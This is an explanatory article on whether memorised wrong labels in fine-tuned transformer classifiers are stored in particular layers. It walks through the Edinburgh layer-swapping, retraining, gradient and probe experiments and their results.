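# Is memorisation localised or distributed across transformer layers? Evidence from fine-tuned language models

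## What would it mean for a memorised example to be stored in one layer?

A model memorises a training example when it learns the answer to that particular example rather than a pattern that also gives right answers for new ones. Language models do both. Some of what they memorise is useful, such as facts about the world or exceptions to a rule, but some is unwelcome, such as personal details, copyrighted passages and mistakes in the training data. Anyone who wants to remove an unwanted memory would like to know where in the model it is stored, and researchers call the search for that location memorisation localisation.

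A language model is a stack of layers, so the simplest form of the question is whether a single layer stores a memorised example. For models that classify texts, the main evidence comes from the University of Edinburgh. Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, deliberately taught small language models wrong labels on twelve datasets, then looked for the layers responsible for memorising them. Dankers (2025) extended this work in a doctoral thesis, *Memorisation meets compositionality in natural language processing*.

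### Layers, the residual stream and the classification head

A transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers called its hidden state. A series of layers then updates these hidden states one after another, and each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so that in the sentence "I love that you found a new job", information about "love" can reach "job". A feed-forward network, often called an MLP, then processes each token separately.

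What matters for localisation is the way a layer makes its update. As *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains, a layer adds to its input and does not replace it, which is why researchers call the running sequence of hidden states the residual stream. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes one step in simplified form as

$$h_t' = h_t + a_t + m_t,$$

where $h_t$ is the hidden state of token $t$ as it enters a layer and $h_t'$ the same token's hidden state as it leaves. The term $a_t$ is what attention adds after reading the other tokens too, and $m_t$ is what the MLP adds after reading $h_t$ alone. In a model with 12 layers, the final hidden state is therefore the initial one plus 24 contributions, two from each layer. Whatever layer 2 writes is still part of the sum at layer 12, unless some later layer writes something that cancels it. Layer 2 also has an indirect influence, because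 layers 3 to 12 all read the sum that it has altered.

The four model families in the Edinburgh experiments share the equation's additive structure but depart from it in some details. All of them rescale the hidden states, a step known as layer normalisation. BERT rescales the sum itself after every addition, while OPT, GPT-Neo and Pythia rescale only the copy that each part of a layer takes as input. In Pythia, the attention and feed-forward parts run in parallel, as in the equation, while in the other three the feed-forward part receives the hidden state after attention has added to it.

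These models first go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict missing or upcoming words in a very large body of text. To make a classifier out of such a model, researchers take off the part that outputs words and put a classification head in its place: a small layer with random initial weights and one output per class. For a task that sorts sentences into positive and negative, the head has two outputs. It reads a single hidden state from the top of the stack, which in BERT belongs to a special marker at the start of the text and in the other three families to the last token. Fine-tuning then adjusts the head and the layers together so as to make the loss small,

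$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i} \log P(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is a training text and $y_i$ the label that the dataset gives it. Nothing in this formula distinguishes right labels from wrong ones. If the dataset lists "I love that you found a new job" as negative (the example is from Dankers's thesis), the loss goes down when the model answers "negative", and with enough passes through the data the model will do so.

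### When a label counts as memorised

A correct answer on a training example does not show that the model memorised it, since a good general rule would have produced the same answer. The usual way to separate the two is counterfactual: would the model give this label if it had never trained on this example? Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measure the difference as

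$$\text{memorisation score} = p_{\text{with}} - p_{\text{without}}.$$

Here $p_{\text{with}}$ is the probability that a model gives the example its listed label after training on the full dataset, and $p_{\text{without}}$ is the same probability after training on the dataset minus that example. Both probabilities are taken over the randomness of training, such as the initial weights. Suppose 97 of 100 models classify the job sentence as negative after training on it with that label, but only 2 of 100 do so when it is missing from their data. The score is then 0.95. With its proper label, "positive", the figures might be 99 and 98, giving a score of 0.01, because the models predict that label almost as often without training on the sentence. Dankers points out that the score describes how likely a given architecture and training procedure are to memorise an example, and does not establish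 what one particular model has memorised.

Estimating the score directly with reasonable precision would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples. Feldman and Zhang reduced this number by training on random subsets, each with 70% of the data, but still needed 4,000 models for the image dataset CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for the larger ImageNet. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) criticises the score for measuring whether a model can generalise to an example from the rest of the data, which is not a direct measure of memorisation.

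Deliberately flipping labels reduces both difficulties. The researcher replaces the labels of some randomly chosen training examples with wrong ones. These are the noisy examples, and the rest are the clean examples. The other sentences in the dataset all suggest that the job sentence is positive, so a model that reliably answers "negative" is very unlikely to have learned that answer by generalising. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation research, gives this as the reason randomised labels are a common tool for studying where in a model memorisation happens, and *Memorization in image classification* (2026) likewise calls them a convenient setting. Because the researcher chose the noisy examples, finding out which examples are memorised doesn't require training thousands of models. The original label is also known, and it shows what the model would probably have answered without the flip.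 The argument is weaker for hard tasks with two classes, where a model that generalises badly will predict some of the flipped labels by mistake.

Dankers and Titov describe flipped labels as somewhat unnatural, because the examples that call for memorisation in real sentiment data might be sarcastic remarks whose literal reading misleads, and a model may not treat those in the same way as random mistakes. The labels also don't determine which solution a network learns. *Memorization in image classification* found that networks which had perfectly memorised the same random labels still gave substantially different answers on unseen images, depending on their initial weights. Two models can therefore memorise the same wrong labels and still differ internally, so a finding about where memorisation happens needs to be based on more than one training run.

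In *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2022) studied memorisation during fine-tuning by permuting up to half of the labels in datasets for named entity recognition, the task of marking names of people, places and the like in a text. BERT's performance first rose quickly as it learned general patterns, then reached a plateau. The model began to fit the noise only after this plateau. Until then, it gave mislabelled words their original labels, so it did worse than chance at predicting the wrong ones. BERT learned no new examples in the third and fourth passes through the data, whatever the noise level, and 30% noise reduced validation performance on the plateau by only 0.9%. A BERT with random initial weights had no such plateau, a difference that Tänzer and colleagues attributed to pretraining. These results show when BERT memorises,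 but not whether it stores general patterns in some layers and memorised exceptions in others.

### Necessary, sufficient, readable

If a model has learned to call the job sentence negative, the claim that layer 8 stores this memory is ambiguous. We can see why by comparing two models that start from the same pretrained weights and are fine-tuned with the same random seed. The noisy-label model trains on the data with wrong labels until it reproduces them, while the original-label model trains on the same texts with their original labels.

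Layer 8 is *necessary* if the noisy-label model stops predicting the wrong label, "negative", when its layer 8 is replaced with the original-label model's. It is *sufficient* if the original-label model starts predicting "negative" when only its layer 8 is replaced with the noisy-label model's. The wrong label first becomes *readable* at layer 8 if a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a layer's hidden states, can recover "negative" from the output of layer 8 but not from that of layer 7.

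A made-up model with four layers shows how some of these claims can be true while others are false. Its hidden state is a single number, and its head answers "positive" above zero and "negative" below. The job sentence enters with a score of +3 because of the word "love". In the original-label model, the layers add nothing, so the answer stays positive. In the noisy-label model, some layers have learned to lower the score for this one sentence. The table gives four ways they might do this.

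| Push from layers 1, 2, 3, 4 | Score after each layer | Necessary layers | Layers sufficient alone | Wrong label first readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, −8, 0 | 3, 3, −5, −5 | 3 | 3 | after layer 3 |
| −2, 0, 0, −2 | 1, 1, 1, −1 | 1 and 4 | none | after layer 4 |
| 0, −4, 0, −4 | 3, −1, −1, −5 | none | 2 and 4 | after layer 2 |
| −2, −2, −2, −2 | 1, −1, −3, −5 | none | none | after layer 2 |

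When layer 3 alone pushes by −8, all three claims are true of it, and it is natural to say that layer 3 stores the memory. When layers 1 and 4 push by −2 each, a probe finds the wrong label only after layer 4, although layer 1 contributed half of the push. When layers 2 and 4 push by −4 each, either is enough to produce the wrong label without the other. An experimenter who replaced one layer at a time would see no effect and might conclude that no layer mattered, which is a good reason to replace several layers at once as well. When all four layers push equally, three of them have to be replaced before the answer returns to "positive". The probe finds the wrong label after layer 2, although all four layers contribute equally.

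Memorisation is localised if changing one layer, or very few, is enough to undo the memorised label, and distributed if no single layer is indispensable and many must change. Because both definitions concern removal, a memory can be easy to remove even when more than one layer contributes to it. For example, when layers 1 and 4 each contribute a push of −2, replacing either one restores the right answer.

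Each layer in the toy model pushes by a fixed amount, but the output of a transformer layer depends on the outputs of earlier layers. Layer 1 might add a signal that identifies the job sentence, and layer 4 might push towards "negative" only when that signal is present. Replacing layer 1 would then remove layer 4's push too, and an experimenter could easily conclude that layer 1 stores the whole memory.

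Readability is the weakest of the three claims. Dankers reviews the main objections to probes: a large enough probe can learn the task even if the model never encoded the property, and a property that is encoded in the hidden state may not influence the model's answer. Sufficiency is harder to show, but a control experiment by Dankers and Titov provides indirect evidence. They trained a whole network on one task but let a second task, which contained the noisy examples, change only two neighbouring layers (1 and 2, 6 and 7, or 11 and 12), forcing the memorisation into that pair. Two layers are evidently enough when memorisation is restricted to them. So even if ordinary fine-tuning spreads memorisation over many layers, a few layers may still have the capacity for it.

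### The generalisation-first hypothesis

Before anyone ran these tests on text classifiers, research on images had suggested that early layers learn features that generalise and late layers memorise the exceptions. Dankers calls this the generalisation-first, memorisation-second hypothesis, or generalisation-first hypothesis for short. It is intuitively appealing because edges and textures are useful for every picture, so it makes sense to compute them early, and a network can handle the exceptions once it has worked out the general rules.

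Some early support came from comparisons of whole networks. In a study reviewed by Dankers, Cohen and colleagues (2018) fitted a nearest-neighbour classifier to each layer's hidden states. This classifier gives an image the class of the training images closest to it. It agreed with the network's final answer from the lower layers onwards in networks trained on true labels, but only in the last few layers in networks trained on random labels.

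Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, applied the same tool to individual images. They placed a nearest-neighbour probe, which takes a vote among the 30 closest training images, after a series of layers. The prediction depth of an image is the first layer from which this probe and all later ones agree with the network's final answer. Across three network designs and four image datasets, typical images had low depths, while mislabelled or visually confusing ones had high depths. In another experiment, they randomised 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The probes assigned the mislabelled images to their original classes in early layers and switched to the new labels only in later ones. By analogy, a probe would classify the job sentence as positive through most of the layers and as negative near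 the end.

All of this evidence is about what can be read from a layer, and the network may not use that information. Baldock and colleagues tested 100 unseen images of a certain difficult kind and found that a probe at layer 4 picked the right class 98% of the time, while the full network was right on only 25%. Prediction depth shows where a network's answer becomes readable, but it doesn't identify which weights would have to change to alter that answer.

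In *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) also changed the weights. They shuffled a share of the labels in CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and trained networks until they had fitted more than 99% of the training data or gone through it 1,000 times. They then measured how easily flat boundaries could separate the classes in each layer, grouping the mislabelled images first by the labels used in training and then by their true labels. At the point in training where the network did best on new images, the true classes were easier to separate in deeper layers, and no layer showed signs of having learned the wrong labels. By the end of training, the late layers separated the mislabelled images by their wrong labels, and the true classes had become hard to separate again. This change appeared abruptly with depth.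 The early layers had hardly changed and still grouped the images by their true labels.

If the late layers do the memorising, undoing their training should undo the memorisation. Stephenson and colleagues took a fully trained VGG-16, a 16-layer image network, and reset the weights of one layer at a time to an earlier stage of training. Resetting only the last convolutional layer (convolutional layers scan the image for local patterns), and leaving the three layers above it unchanged, gave a network more than 90% as accurate as the best one obtainable by stopping the training early. This is evidence that the layer is necessary for memorisation, and it is much stronger than anything a probe can provide, but the 90% figure measures accuracy on new images, not how many wrong labels the network lost.

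Stephenson and colleagues also suggest why networks do not fit wrong labels at first. Images that share a true label tend to share features, so their effects on the weights add up. Images that share a random label have little in common, and their effects largely cancel near the start of training. They also tested a simpler explanation for why the early layers memorise little, that the training signal fades before it reaches them, and found that it does not fade. Their account explains why memorisation comes late in training better than why it occurs in the later layers, and they list the abruptness of the change between layers among the findings that still need explaining.

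Feldman and Zhang conclude that most memorisation takes place below the last layer. To save computing time, they tried to estimate memorisation scores by retraining only the last layer, on top of the hidden states of a network that had already seen all the data. The method failed completely to detect memorised examples, probably because the hidden states already revealed the labels, so leaving an example out of the retraining made little difference. This result is compatible with Stephenson's rewinding, which also worked on a layer beneath the final ones, but it rules out the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which the lower layers only generalise and only the last layer stores the exceptions. The question is unsettled even for images, since *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), by Maini and colleagues, disputes that late layers have a special role.

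Baldock and colleagues expected these findings to carry over to language models, reasoning that deep networks build up their representations in a hierarchy whatever the task, but they did not test this. The findings may not carry over, because the image networks learned their task from scratch, whereas pretraining has already shaped the layers of a fine-tuned language model. Tänzer and colleagues had found that pretraining changes how a model responds to wrong labels. VGG-16 also lacks the residual stream of a transformer, in which each layer adds to its input. Its layers replace their input, so a late layer can more easily overwrite what came before, although Stephenson and colleagues report similar findings for ResNet-18, which does have additive connections. Studies of memorised facts and passages in language models had variously pointed to early, middle and late layers. Dankers and Titov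 therefore applied the flipped labels from the image studies to text, to test whether a sentence like the one about the new job stays positive until the last few layers of a language model, and whether changing those layers is enough to make it positive again.

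## How do researchers test which layers hold a memorised label?

An experimenter can change a layer and see whether the model still gives the wrong label, or measure something inside the model without changing it. Dankers and Titov used two tests of each kind. Layer swapping and layer retraining alter the noisy-label model, while forgetting gradients and probes only measure it. All four tests use the same fine-tuning runs, so any disagreement between them about a layer comes from the tests, not from differences in training.

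### The datasets and the models

The twelve datasets fall into four groups. The five natural language understanding tasks come from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two standard collections of language tests.

| Group | Dataset | What the model must decide | Training examples | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language understanding | WiC | Does a word have the same sense in two sentences? | 5,400 | 2 |
| | RTE | Does one text follow from another? | 2,500 | 2 |
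| | MRPC | Are two sentences paraphrases? | 3,700 | 2 |
| | CoLA | Is a sentence grammatical? | 8,500 | 2 |
| | BoolQ | Does a passage answer a question with yes or no? | 9,400 | 2 |
| Sentiment | SST-2 | Is a sentence from a film review positive or negative? | 6,900 | 2 |
| | SST-5 | The same, on a five-point scale | 8,500 | 5 |
| | Emotion | Which emotion does a tweet express? | 16,000 | 6 |
| Hate speech | ImplicitHate | Which type of hate speech does a tweet contain? | 5,100 | 7 |
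| | Stormfront | Does a forum post contain hate speech? | 8,600 | 2 |
| Topic | Reuters | What is a financial news report about? | 5,000 | 8 |
| | TREC | What kind of answer does a question ask for? | 5,500 | 6 |

In every dataset, Dankers and Titov gave 15% of the training examples a wrong label, chosen at random from the dataset's other labels. RTE has about 375 of these noisy examples and Emotion about 2,400. Seven of the datasets have only two classes, so the wrong label is always the other class, whereas a Reuters report can receive any of seven wrong topics. The Reuters data includes only reports with a single topic, because a report about both trade and shipping might otherwise get a "wrong" label that was correct.

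The four models are BERT-base, OPT-125m, GPT-Neo-125m and Pythia-160m. Each has 12 layers and about 85 million parameters, not counting the embeddings, which give each token its initial hidden state. BERT was pretrained on 3.3 billion tokens, OPT on 180 billion, and GPT-Neo and Pythia on 300 billion each.

The input embeddings stay frozen during fine-tuning, so a model can memorise only in its layers or in the small classification head trained with them. Training lasts 50 epochs, or passes through the data, which is well past convergence, because the aim was to study memorisation rather than build the best possible classifier. Dankers and Titov saved each model twice, once when its training accuracy exceeded 99.3% and again after the last epoch. Even if every remaining mistake at the earlier checkpoint were on a noisy example, the model would already give the wrong label for more than 95%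 of the noisy examples. The later checkpoint is the noisy-label model, and only the gradient test uses the earlier one.

Each noisy-label model forms a pair with the original-label model that has the same random seed. The seed fixes the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the head. Three seeds, twelve datasets and four model families give 144 pairs.

### Layer swapping

To swap layers, the experimenter copies a window (a run of consecutive layers, such as layers 4 to 6) from the original-label model into the same position in the noisy-label model. The mixed model then classifies the training examples again without further training, and the experimenter counts how many of the wrong labels it no longer predicts. A 12-layer model has 78 possible windows: twelve of one layer, eleven of two, and so on up to one of twelve.

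Dankers and Titov measure the result as the memorisation error. Let $e(W)$ be the share of noisy examples for which the model no longer gives the memorised wrong label after a change to window $W$. The memorisation error is then

$$E(W) = \frac{e(W)}{e(\text{all 12 layers})}.$$

The division matters because even changing all twelve layers may not bring the raw share up to 1. With retraining, for example, a model trained only on clean examples has never seen the noisy ones, but on a hard task it will sometimes predict the wrong label without having memorised it. If it does so for 30% of the noisy examples, the raw share is 0.7 when all the layers change. If retraining six layers then gives a raw share of 0.42, the memorisation error is 0.42 / 0.7 = 0.6. For swapping, the correction should be small, since the original-label model has learned the right label of every noisy example. An error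 of 1.0 means that changing the window removes as many wrong labels as changing every layer does, which may be fewer than all of them.

The measure counts changed answers but ignores changes in strength. In the toy model of the previous section, a swap that moved the job sentence's score from −5 to −1 would not count, because the answer would still be negative. In datasets with more than two classes, any answer other than the memorised one counts as an error, even if it is not the original label either. A swap that damaged the model would therefore get a high score. To rule this out, Dankers and Titov also checked the clean examples, and found that the mixed models got only 0.3% of them wrong on average over all windows.

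The measure also averages over all noisy examples. If each wrong label depended on exactly one layer, but that layer differed between examples, swapping any single layer would remove about a twelfth of the wrong labels. The resulting error of about 0.08 would look like evidence that no layer mattered much. Dankers and Titov acknowledge that they studied the noisy examples as a group, and that individual memories could be more localised than the group results suggest.

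To compare layers, they also give each one a score. For every window length, they average the errors of all windows that include the layer, and then they average over the lengths. A layer's score therefore depends partly on its neighbours. If layer 1 held the entire memory, every window that included it would have an error of 1 and every other window an error of 0. Layer 1 would then score 1.0, but layer 2 would score 0.5 despite holding none of the memory, because about half of the windows that include layer 2 also include layer 1. Layer 12 would score 0.08. The ranking is right in this case, but the sizes of the scores are misleading, which is one reason to treat the absolute numbers with caution, as Dankers and Titov advise.

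### What swapping assumes

If the noisy-label model still produces the wrong labels after researchers swap out some of its layers, it did not need its own version of those layers to produce them. If the wrong labels disappear while the answers on clean examples stay the same, the layers were probably important for producing the wrong labels, but this conclusion depends on several assumptions.

One assumption is that the layers of the two models are compatible, so that layer 7 of the noisy-label model can use the output of layer 6 of the original-label model. This isn't true of neural networks in general. Researchers who join the lower part of one network to the upper part of another, a technique called model stitching, commonly train a small adapter between the two parts. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) tested stitching without an adapter on pairs of networks that had shared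 the early part of their training. The models in the Edinburgh pairs share more than that, including all of their pretraining and the order of their fine-tuning data. The best evidence that their layers are compatible is the mixed models' 0.3% error on clean examples, which would be much higher if information could not pass from one layer to the next.

Another assumption is that the model has a sensible answer to give once the memory is removed. *Reason to Rote* (2025) supports this for models that had memorised wrong answers to reasoning problems, such as addition. Even when these models reproduced the wrong answers almost perfectly, their hidden layers contained intermediate results related to the right ones. The models seemed to compute these results first and then use them in higher layers to produce the memorised answer. If text classifiers work the same way, removing the memory should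 restore the original label. But a layer could then matter for a wrong label just because it computes something the memory builds on. Swapping partly avoids this problem, because the replacement layer has also learned the ordinary task.

However, the original-label model, which supplies the new layers, was trained on the correct labels of the same examples. Its layers may therefore actively push towards the right label as well as lacking the wrong one, especially for examples that were hard to begin with. In the toy model where all four layers push the job sentence by −2, three layers have to be replaced before the answer becomes positive if the new layers add nothing. If each new layer pushes by +1, replacing two is enough, since the score is then 3 − 2 − 2 + 1 + 1 = 1. Swapping can therefore make a memory look easier to remove than it is. This bias makes a high memorisation error harder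 to interpret but a low one more convincing, because the wrong labels have survived even though the new layers may be working against them.

Replacing an early layer can also disable later layers that depend on its signals, as in the example in the previous section. Gupta, Saha and Rai (2026), in *Probing Layer-Wise Memorization and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Model Stitching*, made a similar comparison between image classifiers trained with wrong labels ("noisy") and without them ("clean"). When they cleaned the early layers of a noisy network, its deeper layers functioned more like those of the clean network, and memorisation fell drastically. They still concluded that deeper layers dominate memorisation, because a network with noisy early layers and clean deeper ones could not memorise perfectly.

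### Layer retraining

Layer retraining avoids the problem of the donor model. The method comes from the image study *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, and Dankers and Titov adapted it to pretrained models. They reset a window of layers in the noisy-label model to its pretrained weights, freeze the other layers, and train the window for five epochs on clean examples alone. The retrained layers are therefore never fine-tuned on the noisy examples, with either the right or the wrong labels. They again measure the memorisation error. Each window needs its own training run, so this took 2,808 runs per model family, each lasting 3 to 45 minutes.

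The model can still give the wrong label after such a procedure, even though nothing in the retraining data suggests it, because the frozen layers have kept what they learned. Suppose again that layers 2 and 4 of the toy model each push the job sentence by −4. If the experimenter resets layer 2 and retrains it on other sentences, layer 4 still pushes by −4, and the answer remains negative. The other layers evidently contain enough information to produce the wrong label, so layer 2 is redundant for this memory, even though it contributed before the reset.

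If the wrong labels disappear after some layers are retrained on clean examples, this does not show that those layers had stored them. The retraining only constrains how a layer treats clean examples, and many different settings of its weights will classify those correctly. Some of these settings preserve the signals that the frozen layers use to produce the wrong labels, and others destroy them. Chance may determine which kind the training reaches.

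*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* gives an example from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The researchers reset the fifth layer of a small network and retrained it on clean images. During retraining, the network's accuracy on the mislabelled images, measured against their wrong labels, at one point exceeded 70%, but it fell below 10% by the end. The network had therefore reproduced most of the wrong labels with a fifth layer that had not trained on those images since its reset, even though the final result alone could suggest that this layer had stored them. A low error on the mislabelled images after retraining is good evidence that a layer is redundant, but a high error can occur even when the layer was redundant.

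Retraining also has larger side effects than swapping. Dankers and Titov left some clean examples out of the retraining data. The retrained models made errors on 7.6% of these, even though they had been part of the original fine-tuning, compared with 0.2% of the clean examples included in retraining. The noisy examples are also left out of retraining, so some of their wrong labels can be expected to be lost for that reason alone. Swapping has less of this problem because the original-label model was trained on every clean example.

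### Forgetting gradients

A much cheaper test asks which layers would have to change most for the model to forget the wrong labels. The gradient of the loss tells us, for each weight, how fast the loss changes when that weight changes slightly. Training normally follows the gradient so as to lower the loss. Dankers and Titov reverse its sign, which gives the direction that raises the loss on noisy examples and so makes the model forget them. For each layer $\ell$, they add up the absolute values over all its weights, a sum known as the $L_1$ norm:

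$$g_\ell = \sum_{w \in \text{layer } \ell} \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{X}_n, \mathcal{Y}_n; \theta_{M1})}{\partial w} \right|.$$

Here $\mathcal{X}_n$ are the noisy texts, $\mathcal{Y}_n$ are their wrong labels, and $\theta_{M1}$ is the earlier checkpoint, when the model has only just learned nearly all of its training data. By the last epoch, the model fits the wrong labels so closely that the gradients are too small to be useful.

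The test makes the big assumption that the layers with the largest gradients store the memory. Because $g_\ell$ uses absolute values, it is the same whether the model is forgetting the labels or learning them better. It measures how much small changes in a layer affect the model's fit to the wrong labels. A layer can have a large gradient because it stores the labels, but also because everything the model computes passes through it.

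The raw gradients exaggerated the importance of late layers in BERT. They also tended to point to late layers in a frozen model, whose layers had kept their pretrained weights and so could not have memorised anything. Dankers and Titov therefore divided each layer's gradient norm by the same layer's norm in the frozen model. They also subtracted the forgetting gradients of a similar number of clean examples, to remove whatever is involved in forgetting any example. Finally, they rescaled the scores of the 12 layers to add up to 1.

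### Probes that tell noisy from clean examples

The probes in this test use the hidden state of a training example to predict whether the example is noisy or clean, rather than to predict its label. Dankers and Titov chose the noisy examples at random, so they can't be identified from the text alone. If a probe can still tell them apart from the clean ones, fine-tuning on the wrong labels must have changed how the model represents them.

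For each layer of the noisy-label model, the researchers collect the hidden states of training examples and split them into sets for training, validating and testing a probe. The probe is a small neural network with one hidden layer, trained for at most 100 epochs. They repeat the procedure with five random seeds. They evaluate the probe with the F1 score, which combines the share of examples it labels noisy that really are noisy with the share of all noisy examples that it finds. Plain accuracy would be a poor measure because a probe that called every example clean would be right 85% of the time.

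A layer's score is the amount by which it improves on the layer below:

$$r_\ell = F_1(\ell) - F_1(\ell - 1).$$

If a probe reaches an F1 score of 0.30 after layer 3 and 0.45 after layer 4, then layer 4's score is the difference, 0.15. Layer 1 has no layer below it, so researchers compare its probe with one trained on the hidden states of the pretrained model.

An increase in probe accuracy shows that a layer has made noisy examples easier to recognise, but not whether the model uses this information. The increase can also appear in a later layer than the change that caused it. An early layer might mark a noisy example with a signal too faint for the probe to detect, and a later layer might amplify it until the probe can detect it. Researchers would then attribute the memory to the later layer, even if replacing the early one would have removed it.

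### A control experiment with a known answer

To check whether the tests can be trusted, Dankers and Titov needed models whose memorised labels were in known layers. They used the models from the control experiment mentioned in the previous section, in which noisy examples could change only layers 1 and 2, 6 and 7, or 11 and 12. They let the RTE task change every layer so that fine-tuning would alter the whole model, as it normally does. Otherwise, an experimenter could find the right layers just by looking for the ones that had changed.

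They built these models for each of the other eleven datasets. They used two of the datasets, MRPC and TREC, to choose the corrections for the gradients, and the remaining nine to evaluate all four tests. Nine datasets and three possible locations for the memory give 27 cases per model family, each with a single training seed. The main measure is how often a test gives its highest score to one of the two correct layers. Random guessing would do so 17% of the time (2 in 12).

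Swapping and retraining almost always identified a correct layer. Gradients and probes did so in just over 60% of cases, which is far better than chance but not good enough to rely on either alone. The results varied only slightly between datasets, but a good deal between models. For Pythia, gradients did barely better than guessing.

On the two datasets used for tuning, applying both corrections raised the accuracy of the gradients from 0.58 to 0.75 for BERT and GPT-Neo, but left it unchanged at 0.58 for OPT and 0.08 for Pythia, which is about half the accuracy of guessing. Dankers and Titov also tried the $L_2$ norm, which gives more weight to a few large gradients, but it was less accurate overall and reached only 0.25 for GPT-Neo with both corrections.

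Swapping and retraining may be less accurate after ordinary fine-tuning than in the control experiment, where their results were near-perfect. As Dankers and Titov point out, the control experiment suits these tests unusually well. It restricts the memory to whole layers, and the tests replace whole layers, so one of the 78 windows always covers exactly the weights that the noisy examples could change. When all 12 layers can respond to the noisy examples, several may store overlapping parts of a memory, or one may depend on a signal from another. The control experiment can include such cases only within a pair of neighbouring layers.

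The control experiment does, however, make it unlikely that swapping and retraining would miss wrong labels that ordinary fine-tuning had stored in two neighbouring layers. Failing to find such a pair would therefore be real evidence against localised memorisation. The experiment offers much less support for a ranking of all 12 layers when many of them contribute, because it never tested the methods on a memory spread over the whole model in known proportions.

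## Does changing one layer remove the memorised labels, and how many layers must change?

Changing a single layer usually removes only a small share of the memorised labels. Dankers and Titov changed each of the twelve layers in turn, by swapping it or retraining it. With either method, the highest memorisation error from any one layer was below 15% for most of the 48 combinations of model and dataset. In those cases, changing even the most influential layer left in place more than 85% of the wrong labels, the kind that mark a sentence like "I love that you found a new job" as negative.

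This result is unlikely to be an artefact of the tests. In the control experiment, where the noisy examples could change only two neighbouring layers, swapping and retraining almost always identified one of those two layers. Dankers and Titov also found no sudden changes across layers in the F1 score of probes that tell noisy from clean examples, though the score should jump at a layer that does all the memorising. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* similarly reports that most layers in image classifiers were redundant for memorisation.

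OPT-125m on the RTE dataset is one of the exceptions to the 15% figure. Swapping its layer 1 gives an error of 0.2, meaning that about 75 of the 375 noisy examples lose their wrong label. Swapping any one of the other eleven layers gives an error below 0.05, or fewer than 19 examples. Changing the most influential layer therefore still leaves about 300 wrong labels.

### Reading the grids

Dankers and Titov give the complete results of both tests for one model, OPT-125m, on two datasets, RTE (textual entailment) and SST-2 (film-review sentiment). Both tasks have only two classes, so when the model stops predicting a noisy example's wrong label, it predicts the original one.

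The results form grids with twelve rows and twelve columns. The row is the number of layers that change, $x$, and the column is a particular layer, $y$. Each cell contains the mean memorisation error over all windows of $x$ layers that include layer $y$:

$$C(x,y) = \frac{1}{n(x,y)} \sum_{W:\ |W| = x,\ y \in W} E(W),$$

where $E(W)$ is the memorisation error for window $W$ and $n(x,y)$ is the number of windows in the sum. For example, the cell for three swapped layers and layer 2 on RTE has a value of 0.3. Layer 2 belongs to two windows of this length, layers 1–3 and layers 2–4. Swapping layers 1–3 gives an error of 0.5, so swapping layers 2–4 must give only about 0.1 for the mean to be 0.3. Most of layer 2's value therefore comes from the window that it shares with layer 1.

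The first and last columns are easier to interpret because each of their cells describes a single window. Only one window of each length includes layer 1, the bottom layer, where the text enters, and only one includes layer 12, the top layer. The first column therefore gives the error for changing the bottom one, two, three or more layers, and the last column gives the same for the top layers.

In the row for changing one layer, no cell in any grid exceeds 0.2, and the values rise gradually as more layers change. If layer 8 held the whole memory, its cell would be 1.0 in every row, including that one. For each window length, the table gives the error for the bottom window, then the top window.

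| Layers changed | RTE, swapping (bottom / top) | RTE, retraining (bottom / top) | SST-2, swapping (bottom / top) | SST-2, retraining (bottom / top) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.3 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.2 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.0 |
| 3 | 0.5 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.0 | 0.4 / 0.0 | 0.2 / 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.6 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.0 | 0.6 / 0.1 | 0.5 / 0.0 |
| 5 | 0.7 / 0.1 | 0.2 / 0.0 | 0.8 / 0.3 | 0.6 / 0.2 |
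| 6 | 0.8 / 0.3 | 0.5 / 0.0 | 0.9 / 0.4 | 0.9 / 0.3 |
| 7 | 0.9 / 0.4 | 0.6 / 0.1 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 1.0 / 0.4 |
| 8 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 0.9 / 0.2 | 1.0 / 0.7 | 1.0 / 0.5 |
| 9 | 1.0 / 0.6 | 0.9 / 0.3 | 1.0 / 0.8 | 1.0 / 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.0 / 0.8 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 1.0 / 0.9 | 1.0 / 0.7 |
| 11 | 1.0 / 0.9 | 1.0 / 0.6 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 0.8 |

Changing layers from the bottom works much better than changing them from the top. On RTE, swapping the bottom eight layers removes about as many wrong labels as swapping all twelve, while swapping the top eight removes only half as many and swapping the top four removes almost none. The generalisation-first hypothesis would predict the opposite, since it places the memorised exceptions in the late layers. Stephenson and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy in the image network VGG-16 by resetting one late layer. OPT probably differs because noisy examples begin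 to move towards their wrong class in the lowest layers, so changing higher layers comes too late for many of them. Gupta, Saha and Rai also found early changes effective in image classifiers, where cleaning the layers up to a certain depth gave a network that generalised about as well as one trained without noise.

On SST-2, however, the window doesn't have to start at the bottom layer. With seven layers swapped, the cells for layers 1, 2 and 3 are all 1.0. Layer 3's cell is the mean of three windows (layers 1–7, 2–8 and 3–9). For that mean to round to 1.0, swapping layers 3–9 must give an error of roughly 0.85 or more, even though layers 1 and 2 still come from the noisy-label model. The same calculation for RTE gives only about 0.6, though rounding makes this estimate imprecise. The datasets differ in the same way for shorter windows. With three layers swapped, the cells for layers 6,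 7 and 8 are 0.4 on SST-2, as high as layer 1's, but 0.1 on RTE, where layer 1's is 0.5.

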